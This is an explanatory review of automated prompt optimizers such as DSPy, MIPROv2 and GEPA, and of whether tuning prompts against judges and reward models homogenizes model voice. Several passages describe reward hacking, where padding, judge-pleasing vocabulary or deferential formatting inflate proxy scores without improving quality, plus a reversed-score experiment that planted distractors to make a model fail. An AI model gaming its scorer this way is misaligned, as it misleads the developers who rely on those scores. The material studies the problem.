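# Automated prompt optimization and the homogenization of model voice

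## Prompts, scores and what a model's voice is

Automated prompt optimization is a way of improving a language model's output by rewording its instructions. A program called a prompt optimizer tries different wordings, scores the answers each one produces on a set of examples, and keeps the wording with the highest score. Developers can run it on a system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, so that a single accepted edit affects every later reply. Prompt optimization leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas preference training raises a score by changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. When another model scores the answers, the score depends on style as well as content, so optimizing for it can change how long the replies are, how confident they sound and which phrases they repeat. Critics worry that this makes outputs more alike,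 which researchers call homogenization.

### What a prompt changes and what training changes

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures these texts as a tree. Each node is the text so far, each edge is a possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model's weights determine the probability of each edge. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along its path. A prompt, including a system prompt, is the start of a path and selects the subtree of texts that begin with it. Given the prompt, the probabilities of all the complete texts in that subtree add up to one.

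A few words in a prompt can greatly change what a model writes. In the same paper, Rios-Sialer asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for a very short love story about a nurse, collected about 200 stories for each of several fixed openings, and had three other models label them. With the opening "At the altar, the nurse and", the average score for a male nurse was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "his partner" raised it to 0.87. It also raised the score for a same-sex couple from 0.03 to 0.20, although the added words do not specify the partner's gender. The model's weights were the same throughout. Even so, some stories introduced a man as a new main character and made the nurse a woman again. A prompt therefore shifts a distribution that training has already shaped, but does not always override it.

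Training moves the probabilities themselves. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had no training to act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, typically in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions.
- Preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, to make the preferred kind more probable.
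- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own attempts and makes the attempts that earn a high reward more probable.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, describes this sequence for its reasoning model, along with experimental versions that go directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. The stages overlap, since reinforcement learning from human feedback also uses preferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and code, where correctness matters most. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes preference tuning as the stage that gives a model "taste", and says developers often leave it out when they train for reasoning or agent work. Post-training may therefore put much more pressure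 on one model's manner than on another's.

### Quality and the score that stands in for it

A scorer assigns the number that the optimization is meant to raise. It may be a simple check of the answer, a count of human votes, a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score responses), or an automated judge (a language model instructed to grade or compare responses). None of these measures exactly the quality the developer wants.

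Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the difference a notation. Let x be a request, y an answer, and π the model together with its prompt. R(x, y) is how well the answer serves its purpose, and R̂(x, y) is the score it receives. Averaging over requests, and over the answers that the model gives to them, yields two quantities:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)]

Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)]

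J is the intended quality and Ĵ is the proxy score. The optimizer uses only Ĵ. J is an idealization that nobody can measure directly, so researchers approximate it with independent tests or expert review, which have their own errors.

A judge that favours long answers might give a concise answer 7 points and a padded version 8, while readers would give them 7 and 6. A model that pads half its answers then averages Ĵ = 7.5 from the judge and J = 6.5 from readers. If a prompt optimizer adds an instruction to elaborate and the model pads nine answers in ten, Ĵ rises to 7.9 and J falls to 6.1. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score through its errors without improving the quality it stands for. Wahi points out that other methods can exploit the same flaw: training can make the model wordier, and choosing the best-scoring of several sampled answers can repeatedly favour the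 longest.

Wahi describes a similar case in a production system, where a prompt change raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is only one incident, but it is direct evidence about prompt optimization, unlike most research on homogenization.

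The evidence that automated judges favor longer answers is mixed, although this bias is a popular example. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired 50 answers with expanded versions that were mostly filler, and several automated judges preferred the expanded versions. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it audited, though on only one benchmark and with one grading rubric. A developer would have to test a particular judge to know whether it has this bias.

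In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them to control monetary policy. The later and better-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to model training. Early in training, high-scoring answers tend to be good. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

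Wahi's analysis adds two qualifications. First, a scorer that is wrong by the same amount on every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. Second, a harmful error can involve answers that the model already gives often, in which case very little optimization is enough to exploit it. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't hold in every case. The harm depends on which answers the scorer overrates and whether the optimizer can get the model to produce them. Answers with a certain manner may well meet both conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that surface features such as verbosity and deferential formatting are easier to produce than better reasoning.

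### Voice and self-presentation

A model's voice is the set of recurring choices of wording, structure, tone and stance by which a reader or a program can recognize its text. Linguists use a related term, idiolect, for one person's language habits. An idiolect emerges from a speaker's history and stays fairly stable across topics, whereas style is chosen deliberately and can be put on or imitated. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Language"* that the term idiolect fits language models. They compared six models from a 2024 collection with six from a 2026 one, using the same prompts on topics such as climate and maths anxiety. The two groups differed, but each model also had its own profile. Among the 2026 models, contractions ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words.

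Because the prompts were identical, those differences come from the models and not from their instructions. The voice a user encounters is broader, combining habits left by training with the effects of the system prompt. A user who finds an assistant chirpy can't easily tell which is responsible. A prompt optimizer can change only the instructions, but it may learn to write ones that bring out or suppress the habits.

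Self-presentation is the part of voice that makes a model sound more or less confident, expert, warm or agreeable. The term comes from the study of people. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) defines it as behaviour designed to control the impression that others form, and a *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop, Toward User-Oriented Agents* (2020) extends it to conversational agents, where it covers word choice, sentence structure and register. The workshop report lists inspiring trust as one of the goals. Applying the term to a model does not require assuming that the model intends the impression it gives. The same sentence can begin with "It is well established that" or "I think, though I may be wrong, that", and the two openings give the reader different information about how far to rely on it.

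This is why self-presentation matters for honesty, while a taste for contractions does not. But its effect on readers is complicated. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested conversational agents prompted to take either an authoritative or a submissive stance. Participants rated the submissive agents slightly more benevolent, by 0.21 points and at the edge of statistical significance, but the stance made no difference to how much they trusted the agents. The researchers chose the prompts themselves rather than using an optimizer to find the most effective stance.

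### Repetition within a model, resemblance between models

Homogenization is a fall in within-model diversity, between-model distinctiveness, or both. Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to the same request differ from each other. Between-model distinctiveness is how well the answers of different models, or of differently prompted models, can be told apart.

A model can have almost no diversity and still be easy to distinguish from other models. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, give the example of a model that answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke. Suppose a second model only tells jokes about light bulbs. Each has almost no diversity, which is called mode collapse when many other answers would have been acceptable, but anyone could tell the two apart after one joke. If both models learned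 to tell both kinds of joke equally often, each would become more diverse, but they would become impossible to distinguish.

Real models look somewhat like the first pair. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Answers from the same model also overlapped more than answers from different models, averaging 0.66 versus 0.50 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared words. For four smaller models, a prompt to write plain text without formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

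Newer models from the largest labs can still be told apart by their writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed language models a single story, news article or op-ed and asked which lab's model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both named the right lab for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts from the other eight labs. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, may be the reason.

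These results compare trained models, and neither study ran a prompt optimizer. They also need careful reading as evidence against homogenization, because a classifier needs only one reliable difference to tell two models apart. Two models could write stories with the same plot and moral, and a classifier could still separate them every time if one always used an adjective that the other never did.

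### When sameness is wanted

Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types, and which kind of variation is useful depends on the type. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so variation isn't useful there, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A model that always answers "Spain" to the second request is correct but less varied than it could be. Useful variation means different methods of solution for a mathematics problem; different plots, settings or genres for a story; and different views for advice.

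Two papers from 2026 turn this point into a general framework. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that whether variation is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task. Variation is mostly a fault when the purpose is factual accuracy or safety, while uniformity is the fault in creative work or the fair representation of different groups. One request can involve several purposes. For example, when someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, a model should give the same facts about drug interactions and the same warnings about dangerous doses every time, but offer a range of treatments.

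Rios-Sialer reaches a similar position through a different argument, which leaves more of the decision to people. Diversity, in this argument, has no meaning until someone specifies which differences matter, and the people who use a model or live with its effects should specify them. Some homogenization is clearly desirable by this standard. For example, developers try to reduce the toxicity of every output to zero, which homogenizes outputs with respect to toxicity.

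I would expect the two approaches to agree on arithmetic and on toxic output.

A company and its customers may want different things from the voice of a customer-service assistant. Dhingra notes that businesses usually want reproducible answers that fit their brand. A uniform voice is therefore part of the assistant's purpose for the company, though customers might choose differently if asked. Contested questions are harder still, because a model that gives everyone the same well-phrased opinion can seem consistent to its developer but one-sided to a reader who disagrees.

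An optimizer with a single score can't account for these distinctions unless the scorer does. Dhingra argues that training for one objective reshapes a model's outputs in every context. A system prompt plausibly has a similar reach, since the same instructions precede a request for a dosage and a request for a poem. An instruction to sound authoritative might raise Ĵ on both, but it would not make the dosage more accurate and could make the poem worse. Does optimizing how a model presents itself against a proxy make the model less distinctive, honest or useful?

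## How automated prompt optimizers work

A prompt optimizer automates what a developer does when improving a prompt by hand. It starts from a first prompt, called the seed, and repeats four steps: propose a new prompt, run the model with it on example requests, score the answers, and keep or discard the prompt. When its budget runs out, it returns the best prompt it has found.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, write this search as a maximization. With p for the prompt, and the earlier symbols for requests, answers and proxy scores, the optimizer looks for

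p* = arg max over p of E[R̂(x, y)]

where the model produces each answer y from the prompt p and the request x.

The search is hard because a prompt can be any string of text. The optimizer also has no gradient, the signal used in ordinary training to adjust each weight. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* that developers usually have few examples and the budget for only a few runs. Random changes of wording would waste most of those runs. Optimizers therefore rely on a language model, called the proposer, to write promising candidates. The proposer can be the same model that answers the requests or a stronger one.

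### The early optimizers

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) set the basic pattern. It gives a language model worked examples of a task, has the model propose instructions that could have produced them, and keeps the instructions that score best. OPRO (2023) added a record of earlier attempts, so the model writes each new instruction using the previous ones and their scores. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues note that the model must then infer which part of an instruction accounts for its score.

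A score doesn't show why a prompt failed, and the next group of methods added written explanations. In ProTeGi (2023), a model reads some wrong answers and writes a criticism of the prompt, for example, that the prompt doesn't explain what to do when a question has no answer. This criticism then guides the edit. Researchers call it a textual gradient because, like the gradient in training, it indicates a direction for the next change. TextGrad (2024) passes criticism backwards through systems that make several model calls, so criticism of the final answer can lead to a change in an earlier step.

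The methods also differ in which prompts they revise next. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025), which introduces a later optimizer, describes ProTeGi as keeping a short list of the best candidates and TextGrad as working only from the top one. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, both from 2023, imitate biological evolution by keeping a whole population of prompts. A language model mutates one prompt or combines two, and the optimizer keeps the higher-scoring results. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions that tell the model how to mutate a prompt.

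An optimizer can train the model that proposes prompts. Gao and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the proposer for system prompts that help a second, frozen model answer correctly.

### DSPy and MIPROv2

DSPy is a programming framework for building applications that call a model several times. A DSPy program consists of modules, each of which is a model call with its own prompt. One module might write a search query, a second might summarize the search results, and a third might answer the user's question. The developer declares each module's inputs and outputs and briefly describes its task. The developer also supplies a metric, which is a function that scores the program's output. An optimizer then tunes the prompts to raise the score. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), it can tune two parts of a prompt: the instruction, which describes the module's task, and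 the demonstrations, which are worked examples.

DSPy's *Tutorial* on privacy shows how much the metric decides. In its program, a small trusted model rewrites a user's private request so that a larger external model can help without seeing personal details. A second module uses the external model's reply to write the final answer. An automated judge compares that answer with a reference answer, in both orders, and counts the personal details that leaked into the outgoing request. The metric is

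score = (quality + (1 − leakage)) / 2

Quality is 1 if the judge finds the answer at least as good as the reference, or if its two verdicts conflict, and 0 otherwise. Leakage is the fraction of the personal details that leaked. The score is the average of quality and 1 minus leakage, so a good answer that leaks a quarter of the details gets (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875. An empty request followed by an empty answer would get 0.5 because it leaks nothing, even though it is useless. The score is the only information the optimizer has about what the developer wants.

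Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced MIPRO, an optimizer that tunes instructions and demonstrations together. Its current version in DSPy, MIPROv2, first makes demonstrations by running the program on training examples and keeping the runs whose scores pass a threshold. The inputs and outputs of each module in those runs become that module's worked examples, so nobody has to write examples for the intermediate steps.

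Next, the proposer writes several candidate instructions for every module. It works from a summary of the data, a summary of the program, some successful runs and any earlier instructions with their scores. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call this grounding and expected it to produce instructions that suit the task.

The optimizer must then choose a combination of instructions and demonstrations. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, MIPROv2 had 18 candidate instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations. If every module has that choice, a program with two modules allows 18⁴ = 104,976 combinations. That is far too many to test, so MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimization. A small statistical model uses past trials to estimate which choices tend to score well, and the optimizer tries more of those. Each trial uses only a random batch of examples. Periodically, the optimizer takes the combination with the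 best average so far and scores it on the full set of examples. At the end, it returns the combination that scored highest on the full set.

With the open model Llama 3 8B, MIPRO beat the baseline optimizers on five of seven programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy. Demonstrations often gave the largest gains, while instructions mattered more when a task had conditional rules. Demonstrations could also affect voice, because a model tends to copy the length and tone of its examples as well as their content. MIPRO's examples are earlier outputs of the program that scored well on the metric, so the program is partly imitating itself. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues measured task scores, not style, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

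The Bayesian search has an acknowledged limit. It chooses among a fixed set of proposals, so what it learns from the trials cannot improve the proposals' wording.

### GEPA step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses what happens in each trial to write the next proposal. Agrawal and colleagues start from the observation that a rollout, meaning one run of the system together with its scoring, produces a lot of text, including the model's reasoning, the output of any tools, and sometimes an error message from the scorer. Reducing all of this to one number discards most of the information.

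GEPA begins by splitting its examples into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a Pareto set, on which it compares candidates. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the program. The pool at first holds only the seed, which GEPA scores on every example in the Pareto set. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool, by the Pareto rule explained below.
2. It picks one module to revise, taking the modules in turn.
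3. It runs the candidate on a minibatch of three feedback examples and saves the traces. A feedback function returns a score and a comment, such as a compiler error or a list of the documents that a search missed.
4. A language model reads the module's current instruction with the traces, scores and comments, and writes a new instruction. This is the reflective step.
5. GEPA runs the revised candidate on the same three examples. If the average score has not risen, it discards the revision.
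6. If the score has risen, GEPA scores the revised candidate on the whole Pareto set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget is gone, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the Pareto set.

The standing request used in the reflective step explains much of what the resulting prompts contain. The model is told to find niche and domain-specific facts in the traces and put them in the instruction, since the assistant may not have them later. It is also told to include any general strategy that worked.

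The log in DSPy's tutorial shows one full iteration on the privacy program. The seed scored 79.8% on 225 validation examples, then 2 points out of 3 on the first minibatch. GPT-4.1 then replaced the two-sentence instruction with a long one that covered how to spot sensitive details, how to generalize them and what format to use. The new version scored 3 out of 3 on the same minibatch and 84.3% on the validation examples.

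Three examples are a weak test. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each example correctly, and a rewritten prompt doesn't change that chance. The rewrite still has about a 34% chance of outscoring the original when each gets three independent attempts. The optimizer therefore uses the minibatch to discard poor revisions with little compute, then makes the main comparison on the Pareto set.

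An optional step, merging, combines two candidates that share an ancestor but have improved different modules. If one has a better search prompt and the other a better answer prompt, the merged candidate gets both. If both changed the same module, it gets the higher-scoring parent's version. Merging raised the average across six benchmarks from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 mini, but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with the smaller open model Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to using the same merge settings for both models.

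GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA shows how much a prompt can grow. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the program searches in stages, or hops. The seed prompt for the second search was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The final prompt for GPT-4.1 mini has several headed sections. According to this prompt, the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, so the second should look for what is missing. If the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region, as in the prompt's example query about the Madeira archipelago in 2011. If the summary is about a song and the question is about its album, the query should look for the album. The prompt also includes a rule against simply rephrasing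 the question. These additions are all advice about searching, and none concerns tone.

### What Pareto selection keeps and what it drops

The Pareto rule in step 1 decides which prompts get to have descendants. A simple alternative is greedy search, which always revises the candidate with the best average. The difference shows up with only three prompts and three tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
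|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Greedy search always mutates prompt C, which has the highest average score, until a new prompt beats that average. It therefore never builds on whatever makes prompt A do so well on task 1.

GEPA finds the best prompt for each task. A leads on task 1, B on task 2 and C on task 3. GEPA then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. No prompt is dominated here. GEPA samples from the remaining prompts in proportion to the number of tasks each leads, so A, B and C each have a one-third chance of being picked.

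If a new prompt D scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, it matches A on the first two tasks and beats it on the third, so A drops out. D leads or ties on two tasks, while B and C lead or tie on one each, so the chances become one half for D and one quarter each for B and C.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule with Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, changing only the selection method. Greedy selection raised the average score by 6.05 points over the seed prompts, keeping a short list of the best four candidates raised it by 5.11, and Pareto selection raised it by 12.44. In the greedy run they illustrate, the search found one improvement and then used the rest of its budget without finding a better one.

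But GEPA uses this variety only to search, and returns a single prompt at the end. With A, B and C in the pool, it returns C, which has the best average. Using the best prompt for each task would have averaged 0.77 instead of 0.60. In the log from DSPy's tutorial, which uses real data, the returned prompt scored 84.3%, while taking the better of the two prompts on each example would have given 90.0%. Some of that difference is luck, since the higher of two noisy scores is biased upwards, but some may be a real improvement that a developer gives up by installing a single system prompt.

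The rule also preserves variety only in which examples the prompts solve. A prompt that gave the model a more distinctive voice but scored slightly lower than another prompt on every example would be dominated and could never be chosen for revision.

### GEPA against training and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at each question and adjusts the weights towards those that scored above the group's average. GRPO needs access to the weights, so they ran it only on the open model. All figures are percentages on test examples that the optimizers had not used:

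| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B, seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, seed | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (private requests) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
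| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every benchmark with both models. It also beat GRPO, which trains the model's weights, on five of six benchmarks. The exception was AIME, where GRPO scored 38% and GEPA scored 32%, a difference of nine attempts out of 150 (30 questions with five attempts each). The ICLR conference version of *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage over GRPO of 6 percentage points on average and up to 19.

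The GEPA paper also reports that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That ratio comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used before it found its best prompt, compared with GRPO's 24,000. The full search on that benchmark had a budget of 3,593. Across the six benchmarks, GEPA's budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts, still far fewer than the 24,000 GRPO had on each. Low cost is a large part of GEPA's appeal. Its runs on GPT-4.1 mini, without merging, cost $86 in total.

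### Independent comparisons

Later work confirms that prompt optimization can produce large gains, but the gains depend heavily on the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 problems from MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, it helped neither model, and for Qwen the search returned the seed prompt unchanged.

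This result does not contradict the gains of 20 and 31 points in the original paper, because the tasks differ. Agrawal and colleagues optimized a program that had to search for the articles, and GEPA's prompt improved the searches. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already contained the answer, so a capable reasoning model with a one-line instruction probably had little to gain from better wording.

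Qwen's gains on mathematics came from getting more problems right, while much of DeepSeek's came from finishing with a complete answer in a format the scorer could read. That would help users, but it isn't better mathematics, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of improvement.

Some apparent gains are only noise from repeated testing. If an optimizer tries k equally good prompts on n examples and keeps the best, the winner will look better than the seed by roughly

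(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences in score from one example to the next. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, GEPA scored nine candidates on 100 examples and σ was 0.181, so luck alone could produce an apparent gain of about 3.8 points. The chosen prompt had gained 1.3 points in validation, and on the test it did 0.8 points worse than the seed. On MATH-500 the corresponding figure was 3.4 points, and the observed gain of 6.0 largely held up on the test. Giummarra and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, since an optimizer's proposals are related to each other and are not independent draws.

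Gao and colleagues explain the dependence on task through a similar idea. Suppose an optimizer compares N prompts on one question, with M sampled answers for each, and prompt n truly succeeds with probability pₙ. The variance it can expect to see among the measured scores has two parts:

((N − 1) / N²) × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) / M + (1 / N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first part is noise from sampling answers. The second is the real difference between the prompts, where p̄ is their average success rate. If two prompts succeed 50% and 54% of the time, with 25 answers each, the noise is about 12 times as large as the real difference, so an optimizer chooses almost at random. If they succeed 20% and 80% of the time, the real difference is 28 times as large as the noise, and the better prompt is obvious.

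Instruction-following resembles the second case, and competition mathematics resembles the first. In their experiments with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GEPA raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1%, but the AIME 2025 score was 46.9% with GEPA and 47.0% without it. More training questions made matters worse on mathematics, because a prompt that helps with one problem can hurt on another, and the effects cancel out.

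Their remedy was to train on very few questions, chosen because changing the prompt clearly changed how well the model answered them. With two such questions, their optimizer reached 54.0% on AIME 2025. The winning system prompt was an instruction to write out thoughts like a person thinking aloud, in plain text without bullet points, and to leave in the doubts and dead ends. The reward depended only on correctness, so an optimizer can change how a model writes even when style isn't scored, if a way of writing helps the model get the answer.

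Other comparisons found no consistent winner. On nine reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, *PrefPO* (2026) measured an average accuracy of 0.875 for its own method, 0.873 for MIPROv2 and 0.870 for GEPA, and each led on some tasks. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) optimized systems of several cooperating models. With an optimizer built on MIPRO, the average gain was 0.1 points when the models exchanged free-form messages and 6.3 points when the messages had a fixed structure. Wahi cites *Naive Prompt Optimization* (2026), in which a simpler search gave competitive results and GRPO was better on some tasks.

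Evidence is also mixed on whether an optimized prompt works well on other models. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini. Scores rose by 9 points on average, more than when MIPROv2 optimized prompts directly on GPT-4.1 mini. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompt did best on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the optimization, but a hand-written prompt beat it on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on algebra with GLM 5. This matters for homogenization because prompts that transfer well could be used across many models, while prompts that don't would keep developers working separately.

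Comparisons with weight training are mixed as well. In *Beyond Weight Updates*, Chen (2026) used GEPA to revise everything around a coding agent's model, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and stored procedures. Success on office tasks rose from 28% to 51%, slightly above the 49% from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on software repairs (52% against 48%) and command-line tasks (55% against 46%). Combining the two methods gave the best result on all three kinds of task, between 61% and 64%. A single researcher ran this comparison, and GEPA could change much more than the prompt.

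### How the prompts themselves can become alike

An optimizer can homogenize both a model's answers and the prompts themselves. There are several reasons to expect the prompts to become more alike.

One possible source of similarity is the proposer, the model that writes the candidate prompts. Developers use a few popular models for this, and each has its own writing habits. The two GEPA prompts described above, for second-hop search and for privacy, come from different programs, but both use headings and lists, and both restate the inputs, explain the purpose, go through a procedure and finish with rules about the output. GPT-4.1 wrote the privacy prompt. Two prompts are weak evidence, and part of the similarity may come from the standing request for reflection that they share. But if a proposer's habits do carry over into its prompts, developers working independently could give their assistants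 very similar instructions.

Shared seeds are another possible source of similarity. All the candidates in a GEPA run descend from one seed prompt, and many developers start with the default prompt from a framework or tutorial. A good optimizer can produce a prompt very different from its seed, as the second-hop example shows. But the scoring doesn't favor changes to wording that has no effect on the score, so a phrase about being helpful and professional could survive from the seed into thousands of finished prompts.

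*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a third cause, which it calls brevity bias: the tendency of an optimizer to settle on short, generic instructions. Its main evidence comes from *The Prompt Alchemist*, a 2025 paper on generating software tests, where repeated optimization kept producing almost the same instruction, to create unit tests that check whether methods behave as expected. The prompts lost the details of the particular software and often kept the faults of the prompts they started from. This is the most direct evidence that optimized prompts can converge, but it concerns one narrow task, and Zhang and colleagues report it second-hand.

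However, many optimized prompts are not short. In *Beyond the Answer*, GEPA's final prompt was often about twice as long as the first. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) cites a finding that existing optimizers produce prompts up to 14.7 times their original length. GEPA's reputation for brevity comes largely from the comparison with MIPROv2, whose prompts include long demonstrations and can be more than nine times as long as GEPA's. A long prompt can still be generic, so length is a poor guide to how much specific knowledge a prompt contains.

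Zhang and colleagues observed a more sudden loss, which they call context collapse. It can happen when a model rewrites all its accumulated notes at every step. In a test on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without notes. The method was Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a memory while a model works and is not a prompt optimizer like GEPA. The risk should apply to any method that has a model rewrite a long text from scratch, including GEPA, which rewrites a module's whole instruction each time. But GEPA tests a revision before accepting it, which would probably catch a collapse this severe.

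Their own system, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It stores what it has learned as separate short notes, each with a count of how often it helped or harmed. One model attempts the tasks, a second draws lessons from the attempts, and a third turns the lessons into new notes. Ordinary code then adds the notes to the collection and removes near-duplicates. ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA raised it to 46.4. On two financial benchmarks, the averages were 81.9 for ACE, 72.5 for GEPA, 70.9 for MIPROv2 and 69.1 for the model alone.

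ACE depends on good feedback. On one financial benchmark, it scored 3.4 points below the unaided model when it learned during the test without correct answers to check against. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that some tasks, such as HotpotQA, often do better with short instructions. Preserving detail in a prompt helps when the task depends on those details, but this is not direct evidence about how varied the answers are.

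Similar prompts may still produce different answers. Rudnicka and Juzek found that models given identical prompts kept their own profiles, so shared instructions alone would not erase the differences that training leaves. But they could still remove differences that developers might otherwise introduce through their system prompts. Measuring that loss would require comparing the answers of many separately optimized assistants, which none of the studies above did.

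None of the six benchmarks behind GEPA's results measures voice, so they can't show whether optimization changes it. A program can score most of them by checking for the correct number in mathematics, the right documents in a search, or compliance with a rule such as using a word at least three times. PUPA is the main exception, since half of its score concerns the quality of the response, and DSPy's tutorial uses an automated judge for that half. An optimized prompt could have made the answers stiffer, warmer or more repetitive without changing the scores, as long as the answers stayed correct.

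The search optimizes for whatever the score rewards. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing the score, so that GEPA searched for harmless-looking additions that made a model fail. The resulting prompt for GPT-5 Mini still had the correct task and answer format, but it also included remarks that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

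## Which styles reward models and automated judges prefer

Researchers have measured the stylistic preferences of reward models and automated judges mostly by giving them fixed pairs of answers that differ in style. A few also train a model against the scores, but none of the experiments described below runs a prompt optimizer.

### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives each answer a single number. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of a request, two answers and a record of which answer a person chose. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard version. With R̂ for the reward model's score, the probability that a person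 prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R̂(x, y₁) − R̂(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the two answers score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the first is chosen is 73%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

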